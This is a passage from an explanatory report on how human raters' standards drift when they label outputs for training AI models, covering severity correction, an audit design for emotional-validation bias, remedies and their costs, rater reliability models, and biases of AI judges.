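The correction cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. After the correction, rejections still rose significantly for three models, compared with 17 before it, and fell significantly for one. The first step left out the model being tested, so votes on that model could not have produced this result.

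Suppose voters reject 19% of a model's pairs in January and 24% in June, while the rejection rate for the other, unchanged pairs rises by 6 percentage points. By January's standard, the June figure would be 18%, so the model has not become worse.

Subtracting the same number of points from every model makes sense only if standards rise about equally for all of them. On Chatbot Arena they did, with rejections rising by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs, 1.76 for the middle third and 1.75 for the strongest. The method would fail if raters had turned against one style, such as long bulleted lists, and none of the reference models wrote that way. It also removes the effect of any other change that all the models share, including harder prompts, which helps when comparing models but does not prove that the raters changed.

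Chatbot Arena's unchanged models kept answering new prompts, so the task varied. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because they would keep the task the same too. They also recommend publishing both the corrected and the raw figures, since users' needs may really have grown.

The number of reference ratings needed depends on how small a drift the developer wants to catch. The formula for repeats gives about 900 per period to detect a fall in approval from 73% to 67%, which corresponds to a rise in severity of 0.3. That is about 2% of a month's ratings for a project that collects 50,000 a month, but almost half for one that collects 2,000.

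### An audit of finished models

Outsiders rarely have data on raters, but they can test the models trained on their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit to look for the effect they suspect, that raters under strain come to prefer immediate, unconditional emotional support. It uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma or grief, 50 about loneliness or lost relationships, 50 neutral requests and 50 on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five answers per prompt from each model and measures features of the text, such as how soon the first validating sentence comes. Another measure is

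(validating sentences + 1) / (sentences that redirect the user + 1)

An answer with five sentences affirming the user's feelings and one recommending a helpline would score 6 / 2 = 3.

The paper makes five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models will show the pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones.
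3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are distressed, affected models will validate far more than they redirect.
5. On borderline safety prompts, affected models will offer more support and fewer standard refusals.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires data that companies keep private. The others could come true for other reasons, such as a company deliberately training its assistant to be warm.

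Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also planned a pilot, but their paper, dated 30 September 2026, reports no results from it. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, to check whether the measurements are reliable and differ between kinds of prompt. It could provide little evidence about human raters, because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the newly generated comparisons used in the preference-training stage.

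Developers with rater data could test the hypothesis more directly. The paper suggests checking whether labels drift within a session, shift for many raters at once, or change after a run of distressing prompts. If labels stay stable once the analyst accounts for topic, model version and guideline changes, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or drawback |
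|---|---|---|
| A different random order for each rater | Good for errors that come from a shared order | Almost free, but each conversation must stay whole |
| Shorter sessions | Good for exam raters, hardly any for preference raters | More breaks or more raters |
| Hidden model names | Plausible, with little direct testing | Almost free, but raters may recognise a style |
| Comparing instead of scoring | Strong for severity drift | Does not show whether either answer is acceptable |
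| Rating each turn of a conversation | Mixed | Several judgements per conversation instead of one |
| Feedback on checkable items | Good for reliance on AI advice, some for sequential effects | Needs items with known answers |
| Recalibration | Common in exam marking, but weak evidence that it works | Paid time for training |
| Down-weighting late labels | No direct test | Loses information and assumes that early labels are better |

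Comparing answers has the best evidence among these remedies, since raters' choices of winner on Chatbot Arena held steady in 2024 while rejections rose. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every time for a forced choice and a separate judgement of whether the answers are acceptable. The second question should take little extra time because the rater has already read both answers.

Model versions as well as prompts should appear in random order, so that drift affects old and new outputs about equally. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who mixed papers from 2019 and 2026, similarly argue that drift may have changed how often annotators chose "annoying" but should have distorted the comparison between the years less.

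Hiding names stops raters from favouring a model by reputation, but does nothing about rising standards, as Chatbot Arena's blind votes show.

Adding two paid 20-minute breaks to six hours of work raises the cost of each label by 11%. Guessing on 5% of items (λ = 0.05) raises the number of labels needed by the same proportion, according to the earlier formula, 1 / (1 − λ)². Breaks that prevent this much guessing would therefore pay for themselves. Any reduction in errors that tired raters share, such as a preference for long answers, would be a further gain.

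Raters have to remember less of a long conversation when they rate each turn, but this was not the best method for every pair of bots in the chatbot study described earlier.

Feedback improved how students relied on assistants and weakened the influence of previous ratings on later ones, so a developer could mix in questions with known answers and reveal each answer after the rater responds. This would be risky for matters of taste, because the "correct" answer would be the majority's choice and raters would learn to predict it.

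The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time. But telling family doctors who worked as examiners how severely they marked did not appear to make them more alike in severity. Showing raters the same marked examples at the start of each session might work better, though the examples could anchor their ratings.

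#### Down-weighting late labels

Giving late labels less weight does very little to reduce random error. Suppose half of the labels come early, from fresh raters, and half come late, from tired raters who guess on a fifth of items. For closely matched answers, the best weight for a late label is 0.8 times that of an early one, but using this weight instead of equal weights helps only as much as collecting about 1% more labels. Discarding the late labels would lose nearly 40% of the information.

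The case for down-weighting late labels is stronger when their errors lean in one direction. In the earlier example, tired raters' preference for long answers shifted the overall result by 3 points. Halving the weight of their labels, which made up 30% of the total, reduces the shift to about 1.8 points and loses about 7% of the information. But the developer has to know that the early labels are better. The mammogram specialists recalled fewer women late in a session without missing more cancers, so down-weighting their late decisions would have been a mistake.

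#### Filters and minority views

Many projects discard raters who often disagree with the majority. This removes careless raters, but also raters who sincerely want something different. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a detailed answer and 20% a brief one. A reward model should learn to score the detailed answer higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If a filter halves the minority's weight because they look unreliable, the split becomes 89 to 11 and the gap between the scores rises to 2.08.

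Repeat items offer a fairer test, because people with a real minority preference should give the same answer each time. Zamaraeva's two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time, and each repeated their own earlier labels more often than that. The difference was much larger for the label "annoying", which suggests that different uses of the phrase annoyed each of them.

Even filtering raters for self-consistency can change the results in ways that are hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were more lenient about harm, and that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

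### Models of changing reliability

A gentler alternative to filtering is to estimate each rater's reliability and weight their labels by it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, describes a common version that gives each rater their own value of *a*, the multiplier used earlier for careless reading. The review notes that a single number, fixed across all contexts, is a limited description of a rater. To represent fatigue, *a* would have to change during a session, as severity changes from day to day in Uto's model of exam marking. Estimating those changes would require many more labels from each rater.

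*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates which answer is really preferred and how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between the two estimates, using each to improve the other, and then trains the language model with weights based on reliability. The method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which many projects avoid to save money. To detect fatigue, a developer could treat a rater's early and late labels as coming from two different people.

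Mou and colleagues model change over time directly, but they do so to decide whether a classifier should label a picture or pass it to a person whose accuracy changes. Their system learns how the person's accuracy tends to vary over a sequence of pictures and records whether the last checked answer was right. The researchers tested it on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of the three CIFAR-10H workers described earlier.

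| Worker whose accuracy the simulation copied | Accuracy ignoring time (%) | Accuracy allowing for change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Gradual change | 93.9 | 94.8 |

The system did about as well when it used the workers' real answers, though with only 200 answers from each worker, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from training the system on the same accuracy curve it was later tested on. Removing all feedback about right and wrong answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback would matter more for a new rater, whose accuracy curve would be unknown, but preference labels usually have no right answers on which to base it.

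Detailed records can also harm raters. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use a record of someone's accuracy over time to monitor them, and want such records used only to decide who handles each case. Logs of breaks and response times carry the same risk. Raters who expect to lose pay for slow answers or long pauses may rest less, which would make the labels worse.

### AI judges instead of people

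Developers increasingly use a language model instead of a person to score or compare outputs. The model's performance doesn't decline with fatigue, and its standard cannot drift from month to month if the developer keeps the same version and instructions. If the developer sends each item in a separate request, earlier items cannot influence the judgement.

A model judge loses that last advantage if earlier scores stay in the text it reads. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines cases where a revised draft carries the previous draft's score, one stage of a system passes its label to the next, or a model sees its own earlier evaluation. It concludes that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones, much as a suggested label can anchor a person. Developers can avoid this by removing old scores before each request, but they can't remove them from a human rater's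 memory.

The order of information within a single request also affects AI judges' scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked judges to score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and varied the order of the criteria in the instructions. The order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shifted with the reference answer, the symbols used for the scores, and the order of the levels in the scoring guide. It recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest, using letters or Roman numerals for the scores, and including a reference answer that deserves full marks.

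A developer can measure these effects by rerunning a model judge with a different order, and reduce them by averaging over several orders. The balanced design in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* needs 12 readings of each story and 8 of each summary, and a person could not judge the same story afresh 12 times.

Changing the order of the criteria does not remove other biases. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs, and that they avoid the ends of the scale, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad models.

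All the labels from one AI judge share its biases, whereas human raters at least differ from one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a model trained on human labels may pass on its raters' biases when it judges another model's answers. As AI judges do more of the rating, such a bias could spread from model to model and become harder to trace.

An unchanged AI judge could still help monitor human raters. If their approval of similar outputs falls over several months while the judge's scores stay level, the raters have probably become harsher. That conclusion would be wrong if they had noticed a real fault that the judge cannot detect, so someone would still have to read a sample of the newly rejected answers.
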